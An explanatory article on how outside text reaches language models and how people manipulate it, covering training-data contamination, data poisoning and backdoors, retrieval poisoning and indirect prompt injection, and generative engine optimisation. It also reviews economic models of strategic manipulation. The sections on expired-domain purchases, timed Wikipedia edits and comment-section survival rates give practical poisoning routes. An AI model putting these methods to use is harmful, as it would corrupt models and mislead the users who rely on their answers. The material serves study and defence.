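# Data contamination and the strategic manipulation of what AI models learn and read

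## How outside text reaches a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train the models on text that other people have written, mostly collected from the web, and many of the products also search the web when a user asks a question. Anyone who can publish a web page, or comment on someone else's, can therefore write text that may end up in a model's training data or search results.

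Some people deliberately place text where language models will learn from it or read it. Companies want assistants to recommend their products, governments want them to repeat an official version of events, and fraudsters want them to give out a false phone number for a bank. Some artists and writers want to spoil models trained on their work without permission. Other unwanted material gets in by accident, and it can also make a model worse.

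### Training and looking things up

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. A model's parameters are the numbers that determine these probabilities, and a large model has billions of them.

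Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets the parameters. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text. At each position, the software compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, then shifts the parameters very slightly to make that token more likely. This lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole text. If the model gives an invented brand, Varnley, a one-in-a-million probability of following the words "the best kettle for hard water is the", then −log p for that token is 13.8, compared with 0.7 for a token with an even chance. Each time the training text completes the sentence with "Varnley", the brand's probability tends to go up a little, and no step in the procedure checks whether the kettle is any good.

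GPT-6 Astra's training text contains more than 10 trillion tokens, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act.

A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers teach it to do so by training it further on chosen examples, on ratings that mark one answer as better than another, and on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming problems. Anthropic (2026) describes the post-training of its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model as "substantial". After training ends, the parameters stay fixed until the developer trains the model again.

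In retrieval, the product searches for documents that match the user's question, adds their text to the question, and has the model answer from them. This does not change the model's parameters, and the next user's question starts a new search.

Outsiders can add material at three points: the training corpus, the ratings and feedback used in post-training, and the documents a model looks up when it answers.

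### One comment about a kettle

Suppose somebody writes on a home-appliance forum, "Three years with a Varnley in a hard-water area and still no limescale. Wouldn't buy anything else." A reader can't tell from the words alone whether the writer is a happy customer or works for Varnley.

For the comment to become training data, a crawler (a program that downloads web pages automatically) has to visit the forum. OpenAI runs a crawler called GPTBot, and Anthropic runs one called ClaudeBot. Both companies also train on text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that its crawler fetched 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts between 2 and 18 June, and the archive was public on 22 June. About 479 million of the addresses were new to Common Crawl, so a page that one crawl misses may well turn up in a later one.

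Most crawled text never reaches a model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated this loss for comments. They took pages with comment sections from a Common Crawl release, replaced the comments with test text, and ran the extraction tool and filters behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Extraction, which removes menus and other boilerplate, kept 71.9% of the comments. Filters for length, repetition, language and quality then removed most pages entirely. Of the pages that still had their original comments, 7.2% passed the filters. Multiplying the two rates gives a comment on a crawled page about a 1 in 20 chance of surviving both steps.

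A comment's wording has little effect on whether it passes the filters, because the filters operate on the whole page. In the same experiment, planted text passed at a rate of 5.5%, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from the rate for natural comments. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their filters only in outline, so the rate for a commercial model could be much higher or lower.

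If the kettle comment gets into GPT-6 Astra's training text, its 40 tokens will make up at most four parts in a trillion of that text. One comment that small will almost certainly change nothing a user could notice, so anyone who wants an effect by this route needs many comments.

They also have to wait. The specification pages Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* give the dates for two successive models:

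| Model | Training data end | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 |

A comment from February 2026 came too late for the first model and could not have affected the second until September, about seven months later. A comment from early June could have affected the second model in under three months. OpenAI's timing is similar. Its crawl for GPT-6 Astra ran until about May 2026, and the model went on the EU market on 3 September.

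Any effect the text has on a model lasts as long as the model does. Anthropic has committed not to retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027. The text can outlast any one model, because developers reuse old crawls. OpenAI's crawled data for GPT-6 Astra goes back to about March 2013 and may still include comments that their authors deleted years ago.

Deleting the comment therefore does less than its author might hope. Common Crawl accepts removal requests from publishers but says it cannot edit its archive files after releasing them. The forum's owner can block ClaudeBot, which Anthropic treats as a signal to exclude the site's "future materials" from training. Only the developer can remove the influence of text that has already shaped the parameters, and no developer is going to do that for one comment about a kettle. The US standards agency NIST (2025), writing about personal data, describes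 two methods of removal. The developer can retrain the model from scratch or from an earlier saved state, or adjust the parameters to approximately cancel the text's influence. The second method takes less computing but gives a weaker guarantee that the influence is gone.

The comment can also reach a model less directly, through user ratings. A reader pastes it into a chat and asks which kettle to buy, the assistant names the Varnley, and the reader presses the thumbs-up button. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists chats that users submit through thumbs and feedback buttons among its possible training material. OpenAI may train on conversations in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, depending on each user's settings. The rating applies to the whole answer, so training on it might make the model more likely to say "Varnley", or more likely to name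 a single product and sound sure of it.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) treats the stages after pretraining as out of reach for ordinary web users, since an attacker would need access to a later part of the developer's pipeline. That seems right for anyone who wants to insert finished training examples, but the feedback button offers a narrower opening to everybody. OpenAI and its vendors also pay professionals to create examples of office work for its models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) raises the possibility that an adversary could infiltrate such contractors, though it notes that researchers have studied the practicalities less.

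Ratings can take effect quickly if a system learns while it runs. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and updated it in real time from what users wrote to it. NIST recounts that users poisoned it in less than 24 hours and Microsoft took it down. The feedback that Anthropic and OpenAI describe goes into training runs instead, so a thumbs-up does not affect the parameters until the developer trains on it and releases the result. The effect then lasts until further training overrides it or a new model takes over. A user can opt out of future use, but the developer decides whether to discard suspect ratings and retrain.

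Text can reach a model faster through retrieval than through pretraining. If someone asks an assistant for the best kettle for hard water, the product might run a search, find a forum page, and pass its text to the model along with the question. A comment on that page is then read alongside a handful of other documents instead of 10 trillion tokens of training data, so a single comment can have much more influence than it could in pretraining.

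OpenAI and Anthropic both use separate programs for this. OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User opens a page when a user's question calls for it. Anthropic has a similar pair. A change to a page opened live can affect an answer within minutes. OpenAI allows about 24 hours for its search results to reflect an edit to a site's robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers should leave alone.

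The effect lasts while the page stays up and the search keeps finding it. It is also the easiest to undo. The writer can edit the comment, a moderator can delete it, the site's owner can block the search crawler, and the search company can rank the page lower. A site can allow OpenAI's search crawler but block its training crawler, so the kettle comment may reach a model through search but not through training. OpenAI warns that robots.txt may not apply to pages that ChatGPT opens at a user's request, whereas Anthropic lets sites block such visits.

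### Poisoning, contamination and optimisation

Whether any of this amounts to an attack depends on why the comment went up and where it ended.

Contamination is the broadest term, covering any material in a model's data that should not be there, whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers use it for two different problems. One is machine-written text in the training corpus, which can cause model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy over repeated rounds of training. The other is leaked test questions, which let a model score well on problems that were in its training data. If a spammer fills a kettle forum with generated posts to sell advertising space and those posts end up in a corpus, that is contamination, even if the spammer never thought about language models.

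Data poisoning requires an intent to influence what a model learns. If Varnley's marketing department posts the same comment on five hundred forums so that next year's models will favour the brand, it is trying to change the models' parameters through their training data. A backdoor is a form of data poisoning in which the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

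If the department posts the same five hundred comments so that AI search will find them this afternoon, it is engaged in retrieval poisoning. One post can poison both training data and search results, but the two attacks require different things of the attacker and have different remedies. NIST's classification of attacks makes a similar distinction. Data poisoning requires control over training data, while indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while performing a task, requires control over that material. Retrieval poisoning includes such hidden instructions as well as false claims that contain no instructions.

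Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or placing content so that AI answers cite or recommend it. It is harder to separate from retrieval poisoning, because it reaches the model by the same route and has much the same aim. Few people would object if Varnley rewrote its own product page to make the limescale figures easy to find and quote. Inventing five hundred customers differs because it involves deception, which can be about the kettle or about who is speaking. Many practices fall in between, such as a "best kettles" list whose author took money from one of the makers. Google draws the line by purpose, and its spam policies cover techniques meant to deceive users or manipulate its search systems, including attempts "to manipulate generative AI responses". Forum comments with optimised links count as spam, but a forum that merely lets visitors post does not.

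Google's rules developed from a long contest over search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of arranging web pages so that search engines rank them higher. Since the mid-1990s, site owners have repeatedly rewritten their pages to suit known ranking rules, and search companies have changed the rules in response. Early engines relied on the words in a page and on keywords that its owner supplied, so owners stuffed pages with popular search terms, and by 1997 the engines were adjusting their rules. Google, founded in 1998, ranked pages partly by the number and quality of links pointing to them. A trade in links followed, along with thousands of sites that existed only to link to others, and by 2004 the engines had added many ranking signals that they kept secret. Google's Panda update of 2011 targeted low-quality sites, and its Penguin update of 2012 targeted link schemes. Google estimated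 that Penguin affected about 3% of English-language searches. In May 2026, Google clarified that its existing spam policies also apply to the AI-written answers in its search, as the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reported.

Site owners in that contest mostly wanted visitors, but the people who try to steer language models have more varied aims. Graf and colleagues consider attackers who use a model to reach its users with particular claims or recommendations, and attackers who want to damage the model itself. The people who try to steer models also include advertisers who pay and users who press a button.

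| Who | What they want | Main route |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and their marketers | A recommendation or citation in AI answers | Web pages, reviews and forum posts that retrieval finds |
| Paying advertisers | A place in or beside the answer | A deal with the company that runs the assistant |
| State propagandists | Repetition of their claims as fact | Articles in bulk, for retrieval and the training corpus |
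| Fraudsters | Victims who trust a false phone number or shop | Planted pages and posts that retrieval finds |
| Saboteurs | A backdoor, or a model that works badly | The training corpus; post-training data if they have inside access |
| Protesting artists, writers and site owners | Consent, payment or an end to the copying | Withheld or deliberately spoiled training data |
| Users and hired raters | Answers they like; occasionally mischief | Ratings and feedback |

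## Why data change once a model depends on them

Search companies kept changing their ranking rules because site owners kept rewriting pages to suit the old ones. People can similarly change the data they supply to any model whose output matters to them. If an assistant recommends kettles based partly on how many forum comments praise them, kettle makers have a reason to produce praise, and the comments become a less reliable guide to the kettles' quality. Endogenous data are data that change because people respond to the model that uses them. A developer can't treat such data as a fixed record of the world, because the current model partly shapes the data collected later.

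Computer scientists and economists developed the theory for systems simpler than chatbots, such as programs that screen applicants, predict loan defaults or rank web pages. It still bears on whether AI developers can undo the manipulation just by retraining on fresh data, which they generally can't.

### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so an admissions office could improve its predictions by counting the books. Once parents know this, they can stock their homes with books nobody reads, and the count becomes a worse predictor. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

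The paper models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each applicant. Contestant sees the rule and may then alter the application, at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will make a change that turns a rejection into an acceptance only if it costs less than 2. Jury's score is the probability that, after Contestant has made the most profitable change, the rule still gives the verdict that was right for the original application.

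Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.05 on this scale. Parents will buy up to 39 books, since 40 would cost the full 2. With a threshold of 100, every household that owns 61 or more gets in. With a threshold of 139, a household with 100 books can just reach it and a household with 99 can't, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted. But a qualified family with 100 books now has to buy 39 more, and the school has to know roughly what books cost to set the threshold.

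When costs have this simple form, Hardt and colleagues can use labelled examples to learn a rule whose accuracy is as close as they like to the best possible. With arbitrary costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that fast algorithms can't find even a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, unless the problem classes P and PLS are the same.

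A rough estimate of the costs can still be useful. Hardt and colleagues took review-spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each feature of a message. Removing a link to malware, for instance, defeats the purpose of the message. They then simulated spammers who gamed the classifier more or less than the estimate predicted. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the spammers did only a small amount of gaming.

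Many companies keep their rules secret instead. Hardt and colleagues don't consider this a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results. Anyone can try to work out an AI assistant's rules this way. A kettle maker, for example, can ask it for recommendations a thousand times and note which pages it cites.

### Where retraining settles

Data can also shift without anyone trying to manipulate the model. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and treat strategic classification as a special case.

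They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that the world produces once that model is in use. The quantity to minimise is the performative risk, the model's average error on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that this model brings about, so retraining on those data returns the same model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) states that the data a stable predictor induces cannot refute its optimality. A developer whose model is stable therefore sees nothing wrong, even though a different model might do better on the data it would bring about. Nobody has collected those data because nobody has released that model.

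Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. A feature x is either +1 or −1, the model assigns heads a probability of 0.5 + θx, and the true probability is 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.1θx. Ignoring the feedback gives θ = 0.2. Repeated retraining leads to θ = 0.222, where the model predicts 72.2% for x = 1 and the coin lands heads 72.2% of the time. Squared error is lowest at θ = 0.25, where the model predicts 75% for x = 1 but the coin lands heads 72.5% of the time. The overconfident prediction lowers the error because it makes the coin's outcome more predictable.

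Whether retraining reaches a stable point depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the parameters. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is below 1, the models converge quickly on a single stable point. Otherwise they may never converge, and Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which they don't.

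In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts a half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then produces 1, 0, 1, 0 without end, and no stable point exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that jumps in the outcome, like the one at a half, are common in practice because they arise whenever somebody acts on a prediction only above some threshold. An AI search product that reads only the ten best-ranked pages has such a threshold.

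Perdomo and colleagues tested repeated retraining in a simulation of a lender, using real data on 18,357 borrowers. Applicants could shift three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. The model settled within a few rounds when shifting these features was hard and diverged when it was easy. Adjusting the model by one small step per round also led it to settle when shifting was hard, even though none of the settings met the theorem's condition for that method, so the condition is evidently stricter than necessary, at least here.

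Retraining can reach a stable point without producing a good model. Stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss has enough curvature and the sensitivity is low, but they can be far apart at higher sensitivities. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges, as the theorem guarantees, but to the model with the highest performative risk.

### Why it helps to trust the signal less

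*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows which way retraining errs when some people manipulate a signal more than others. Its model applies equally to the kettles and to a search engine that ranks sites by text their owners can optimise.

Each kettle maker has a true quality q and a readiness to manipulate g, which covers budget, skill and lack of scruples. Across makers, q and g are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The model's only input is the amount of praise online, x, and it predicts quality as b times x. The weight b is how heavily the model relies on praise. When b is higher, manipulation raises predicted quality more, so makers manipulate more, and praise becomes x = q + b·g.

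Before makers respond to the model, praise equals quality, so the developer sets b, the weight on praise, to 1. Makers then start manipulating praise, which accounts for half the variation in the new data. The best weight for those data is 1/(1 + b²), which is 0.5. At that weight, makers gain less from manipulation, so praise reflects quality more closely and the next retraining gives a weight of 0.8. Further retraining gives 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, in narrowing swings around 0.68, where the formula returns the same weight. If makers had responded three times as strongly, the weight would have ended up alternating indefinitely between about 0.13 and 0.87.

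Once makers have adjusted, the prediction misses true quality by (b − 1)q + b²g, so the mean squared error is (1 − b)² + b⁴. Frankel and Kartik divide this error into two parts. One comes from information that manipulation has destroyed, which no weighting of the data could recover. The other comes from failing to make the best use of the information that remains.

| Weight on praise | Information destroyed | Information badly used | Total error |
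|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore praise) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 (best commitment) | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 (where retraining settles) | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 (ignore manipulation) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

At 0.68 the developer makes the best possible use of the data, so reducing the weight slightly adds almost no error through neglect of good data. The reduction also weakens every maker's incentive to manipulate, which lowers the error in proportion to the change. Lowering the weight therefore helps until about 0.59, below which further reductions add more error than they remove. The retraining sequence passed close to this point. At 0.61 the error was 0.291, but a weight of 0.73 looked better on that round's data, so the developer moved away.

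Keeping the weight low is difficult. Praise that makers produce in response to a weight of 0.59 is honest enough to justify a weight of 0.74, so the developer will see a reason to raise the weight with each new analysis. If the developer does, manipulation returns. Competition makes restraint harder. Frankel and Kartik argue that one bank among many can't change how borrowers behave, so a bank that deliberately underuses credit data only puts itself at a disadvantage. A small AI search company would be in the same position, since kettle makers would hardly notice its restraint. A company with Google's share of searches might influence them enough to benefit from restraint.

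The recommended discount is moderate. When q and g are independent, the best weight is always at least about 79% of the weight at which retraining settles, however easy manipulation becomes. When a model uses several signals, Frankel and Kartik suggest discounting the most manipulable ones most. The argument also depends on makers differing in g. If they all manipulated equally, the developer could subtract a constant and recover quality exactly.

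It can even reverse if g is part of what the designer wants to predict. A college, for example, may value the ability to prepare for a test as well as the aptitude the test measures. With the numbers above, if g makes up more than about 38% of what the designer wants to predict, the best weight is higher than the weight at which retraining for that mixed goal would settle. That seems unlikely for kettles, because skill at planting reviews doesn't make a kettle better.

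### Publishers who compete for citations

Frankel and Kartik's model has one designer choosing one weight. In AI search, publishers also react to each other, because each site gains citations at other sites' expense. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models this competition.

Each publisher's document is a point in a space where nearby points have similar meanings. The platform takes the k documents closest to the user's question, averages them, and mixes the average with its own prior knowledge to produce an answer, which is another point. It then divides credit among the publishers according to how close their documents are to the answer. Publisher i's utility is

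uᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · d(xᵢ, xᵢ⁰)

Here rᵢ is the publisher's attribution score, its share of the credit. The second term is the penalty for departing from its original document, where d is the squared distance between the current version xᵢ and the original xᵢ⁰, and λᵢ is the weight the publisher puts on staying close to the original. Publishers take turns, and each changes its document whenever it can find a version with a higher utility. The system is stable if it reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no publisher can gain by changing its document alone.

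Under winner-takes-all attribution, the document closest to the answer gets all the credit. Dekel and colleagues use an example with three publishers to show that this can keep publishers revising their documents forever. Their current documents are at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on a line, all three originals are at 0.5, and the answer is the average of the current positions, 0.7. The middle publisher therefore gets all the credit. The publisher at 0.5 then moves to 0.8, halfway between the other two, which brings the average to 0.8 and gives that publisher all the credit. Next, the publisher at 0.7 moves to 0.85 and wins, and then the publisher at 0.9 moves to 0.825 and wins. The moves keep shrinking, but each one still raises the mover's payoff by more than 0.75.

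Those three could have stayed at 0.5 and shared the credit, and no one would have gained by leaving. Other winner-takes-all games have no equilibrium. Dekel and colleagues prove this for a family of games with five or more publishers, in which one starts at the opposite end of the line from the rest and the penalty for departing from the original is fairly large. If all of them published the same thing, at least one would be so far from its original that its small share of the credit wouldn't make up for the penalty. If they published different things, one of them could take all the credit by moving. These games lack an equilibrium because credit jumps suddenly between none and all.

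Softer rules remove the jump. A softmax rule gives each publisher a share that falls exponentially with its distance from the answer. A linear rule starts from equal shares and adjusts each in proportion to how much closer the publisher is than the average of the others. Of the three rules, only the linear one guarantees convergence, and only when the platform uses every publisher's document (k = n). In that case, a single function of all the documents rises whenever any publisher improves its own utility. The function has an upper limit, so publishers eventually run out of worthwhile moves.

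The guarantee no longer holds when the platform reads only some of the documents, as any product that searches the web must. Dekel and colleagues give an example in which three publishers under the linear rule return to where they started after eight moves, each of which benefits the publisher making it. Softmax has no guarantee in either case, but in simulations with five publishers and every document in use, all 500 runs in each setting settled under softmax, while winner-takes-all runs hardly ever did. Runs under the linear and softmax rules were less likely to settle when the platform used fewer documents.

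A stable system does not necessarily serve users better. Dekel and colleagues measure users' welfare by how close the answer is to the question and how close the credited documents are to the answer. In most of the simulations, the unstable winner-takes-all rule scored highest on both. Publishers fared worse under it, since the total credit is fixed and they spent more on rewriting. Winner-takes-all also gave less relevant answers than the softer rules when the platform relied only on publishers' documents and not on its own knowledge. The best rule depends on how much weight publishers' interests get. Winner-takes-all is best if they matter little, softmax if they matter a lot, and the linear rule in between.

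In this model, a document's relevance depends only on its distance from the question, not on whether it is true. A false document about kettles is as relevant as an accurate one at the same distance. The simulations therefore show how much publishers would rewrite under each rule, but not whether the rewriting would mislead anyone.

### Etsy listings after ChatGPT

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, looked for this kind of adaptation in more than six million product listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers that gets a large share of its referrals from ChatGPT. About 1.06 million of the listings dated from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and 5 million from after it. They define a mecha-nudge as a change in how choices are presented that systematically influences AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people. The definition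 doesn't require intent.

To measure the change, they had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini act as a very selective shopper and mark each listing "select" or "pass". They balanced the sample so that both verdicts were equally common, which means a verdict carries exactly one bit of information for someone who hasn't seen the listing. They then trained two versions of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict the verdicts, one with the listing's text and one without it. A listing's machine-usable information is the log₂ probability that the version with the text gives to the actual verdict, minus the log₂ probability that the version without it gives. They trained separate pairs for each period and tested them on listings held back from training.

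Listings from before ChatGPT carried an average of 0.645 bits out of a possible 1, and later ones carried 0.788. The increase of 0.143 bits is about 40% of the 0.355 that was still possible. This means the typical probability that the smaller model gave to the correct verdict rose from about 78% to 86%.

A listing becomes more informative if it makes either acceptance or rejection easier to predict, and the word "junk" tended to make rejection easier to predict, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5-mini favored the newer listings. The measure also leaves out the quality of the goods. Frankel and Kartik's theory concerns how much a signal reveals about quality, and a listing could reveal more about GPT-5-mini's verdict while revealing less about whether the product is good.

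The increase came in two waves. Relative to July–September 2022, listings from the first half of 2023 carried 0.110 bits more. The difference shrank to 0.054 by the first half of 2024, then grew to 0.088 and then 0.120 in the first half of 2025. The second wave coincides with OpenAI's October 2024 release of ChatGPT Search, which could read live listings. Frey and Ethayarajh suggest that early efforts faded as sellers found no reward in them, because ChatGPT could at first draw only on its training data.

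Several other explanations fit the results poorly. Official drug labels, which manufacturers have little freedom to reword, showed no change (0.003 bits). Listings grew longer, but a rise of 0.122 bits remained after controlling for length, price, ratings and reviews. When Frey and Ethayarajh had GPT-5-mini rewrite old listings, the gain was only 0.019 bits. An AI-text detector flagged fewer than 4% of the newer listings as mostly machine-written. But the rewriting test kept each listing's facts the same, so it can't rule out that sellers took advice from AI tools on which facts to include.

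People seem to have noticed little. In a survey with 525 valid respondents, newer listings carried 0.015 fewer bits of information about people's own choices, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rise was large for clothing (0.290) and electronics (0.248) and close to zero for art and collectibles, where buyers tend to dislike signs of AI.

It is much harder to tell whether sellers meant to influence AI. Frey and Ethayarajh have listings but no record of why anyone wrote them, and they don't claim that ChatGPT caused the change. *The Quiet Rewrite*, a summary from the researchers' own business school, Chicago Booth, describes Etsy seller forums full of people debating how to optimise for automation, so some of the change was probably deliberate. Other sellers may have copied successful shops, or asked a chatbot what a human buyer would think and revised their text to match.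 Deliberate optimisation explains the first wave least well, because ChatGPT couldn't open a live Etsy listing in early 2023.

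## How planted text gets into a training corpus

Developers crawl the web, extract the text from each page, filter it and remove duplicates, losing or discarding most web text along the way. Some also have another model rewrite what remains. They designed these steps to remove junk and repetition, so any effect on planted text is mostly incidental.

### From web page to corpus

A crawler first has to fetch the page. Common Crawl saves the HTML that a site's server sends but doesn't run the page's JavaScript, so it misses any text that JavaScript adds in the browser. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving machine-generated text to AI crawlers, to waste their time or spoil training data. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents of such text from three of the addresses.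 It stored none from the other five, in one case because the site blocked AI crawlers and in another because the site needed JavaScript to display its text.

Whether readers' comments then survive extraction depends on the tool and its settings. The widely used Trafilatura is designed to capture comments, according to *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026). But *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a corpus of German academic web pages whose developers ran Trafilatura with comments switched off. Dolma 3, the open corpus that Graf and colleagues studied, uses Resiliparse, a more permissive tool. In tests for *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark of extraction tools, Resiliparse kept 22.8% of the boilerplate snippets it should have removed, compared with 6.6% for Trafilatura. Even before any filter runs, a comment about a kettle could therefore have a good chance of entering one corpus and no chance of entering another.

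*FLUX* (2026) notes that most filtering pipelines for Common Crawl have a similar design, with rules against repetition, a language check and rough quality thresholds. Many add a classifier, a small model that scores each page's quality. These filters depend on a page's form and hardly at all on whether it is true. Zhang and colleagues tested them on the output of Poison Fountain, a service that generates technical text and computer code with deliberate errors. When they checked a sample by hand, 66.5% of the code documents had defects such as broken logic. The filters used for StarCoder2, a code-writing model, passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the checked documents that passed, 65.2% were defective, so filtering barely changed the proportion.

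Three public pipelines kept very different shares of Poison Fountain's ordinary text: C4 kept 50.8%, FineWeb 13.0% and DCLM-baseline 0.1%. DCLM-baseline also kept only 0.2% of ordinary crawled pages, so its low rate does not reflect a better ability to spot errors. Zhang and colleagues filled pages with meaningless generated text and varied only the format. FineWeb's filters passed 91.9% of the pages with normal punctuation, but only 16.4% of those missing punctuation at the ends of paragraphs.

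Deduplication removes repeated documents. *RefinedGAW* reduced 786 million extracted documents to 111 million by removing exact copies. This hinders anyone who publishes the same page at many addresses. One site in Zhang and colleagues' study did so, and its 179 captures came down to 55 distinct documents. Deduplication is much less of a problem for someone who posts comments, because the usual check compares whole documents, and the same comment on five hundred forum pages produces five hundred different documents. Graf and colleagues found that adding a document-level deduplication step had no effect on survival.

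Text that passes all these steps may still not be used in training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens drawn from a pool of 9 trillion cleaned ones, with some higher-quality text repeated. A planted comment in the pool might therefore never reach the model, or might reach it several times.

### Expired domains and well-timed edits

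Before anyone had measured how comments fare in this process, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could sometimes avoid the uncertainty of crawling. The paper described two weaknesses, both of which arise because people collect data at one time and check or use it at another.

The first method targets datasets that consist of web addresses. Image datasets such as LAION-400M list the addresses and captions of pictures, because distributing the pictures themselves would raise problems of storage, privacy and copyright. Anyone who trains on the dataset has to download the pictures from those addresses. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can choose what the downloader receives. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images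 in LAION-400M.

The researchers also bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests that arrived, answering them only with error messages. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack and found none. Only one domain fit the pattern, but it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements in place of the old pictures.

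Cryptographic hashes can prevent this attack. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. If the dataset lists each picture's hash, the downloader can discard pictures that no longer match. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them.

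Many people still have a reason not to check hashes. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A hash can't distinguish a malicious replacement from a picture that a site has harmlessly resized, so strict checking would have discarded most of the usable data. Three datasets released after the warning had no hashes. Text corpora built from Common Crawl mostly avoid the problem, because its archive stores the pages themselves.

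The second weakness is that developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. Its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. In 2022, software copied the English edition's articles twice a month in a predictable order. Someone could therefore make a false edit shortly before the software reached an article, leaving editors too little time to undo it.

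Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that this method could have placed false text in 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure. Of the 35 other language editions they analysed, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

They suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until trusted editors' corrections could be added. Even a one-day delay would have helped. Of the edits that were eventually reverted, editors undid 50% within five minutes and about 90% within a day.

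Wikipedia's snapshots have since changed, but not in either of these ways as far as the public record shows. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a public work log, records a decision to introduce a new type of export and reduce snapshots to one a month. The new exports come from a stored table of page histories, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. Neither log mentions random ordering or a waiting period, and the older system still produces one of the main article files. Monthly snapshots give an attacker fewer opportunities, but a false edit can still end up in one. Developers who pay for Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, get "credibility signals" that help them vet the data.

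### From a comment section to Dolma 3

Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could reach the much larger remainder through comment sections on ordinary websites. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the chances of getting through each stage:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

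Each probability after the first applies only to material that passed the previous stage. Graf and colleagues estimated the first by scanning 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and detecting comments on 3.4% of them. They estimated the others with a simulation in which they replaced comments.

| Stage | Share that passes | Left from 1 million pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
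| Comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes the English-language check | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

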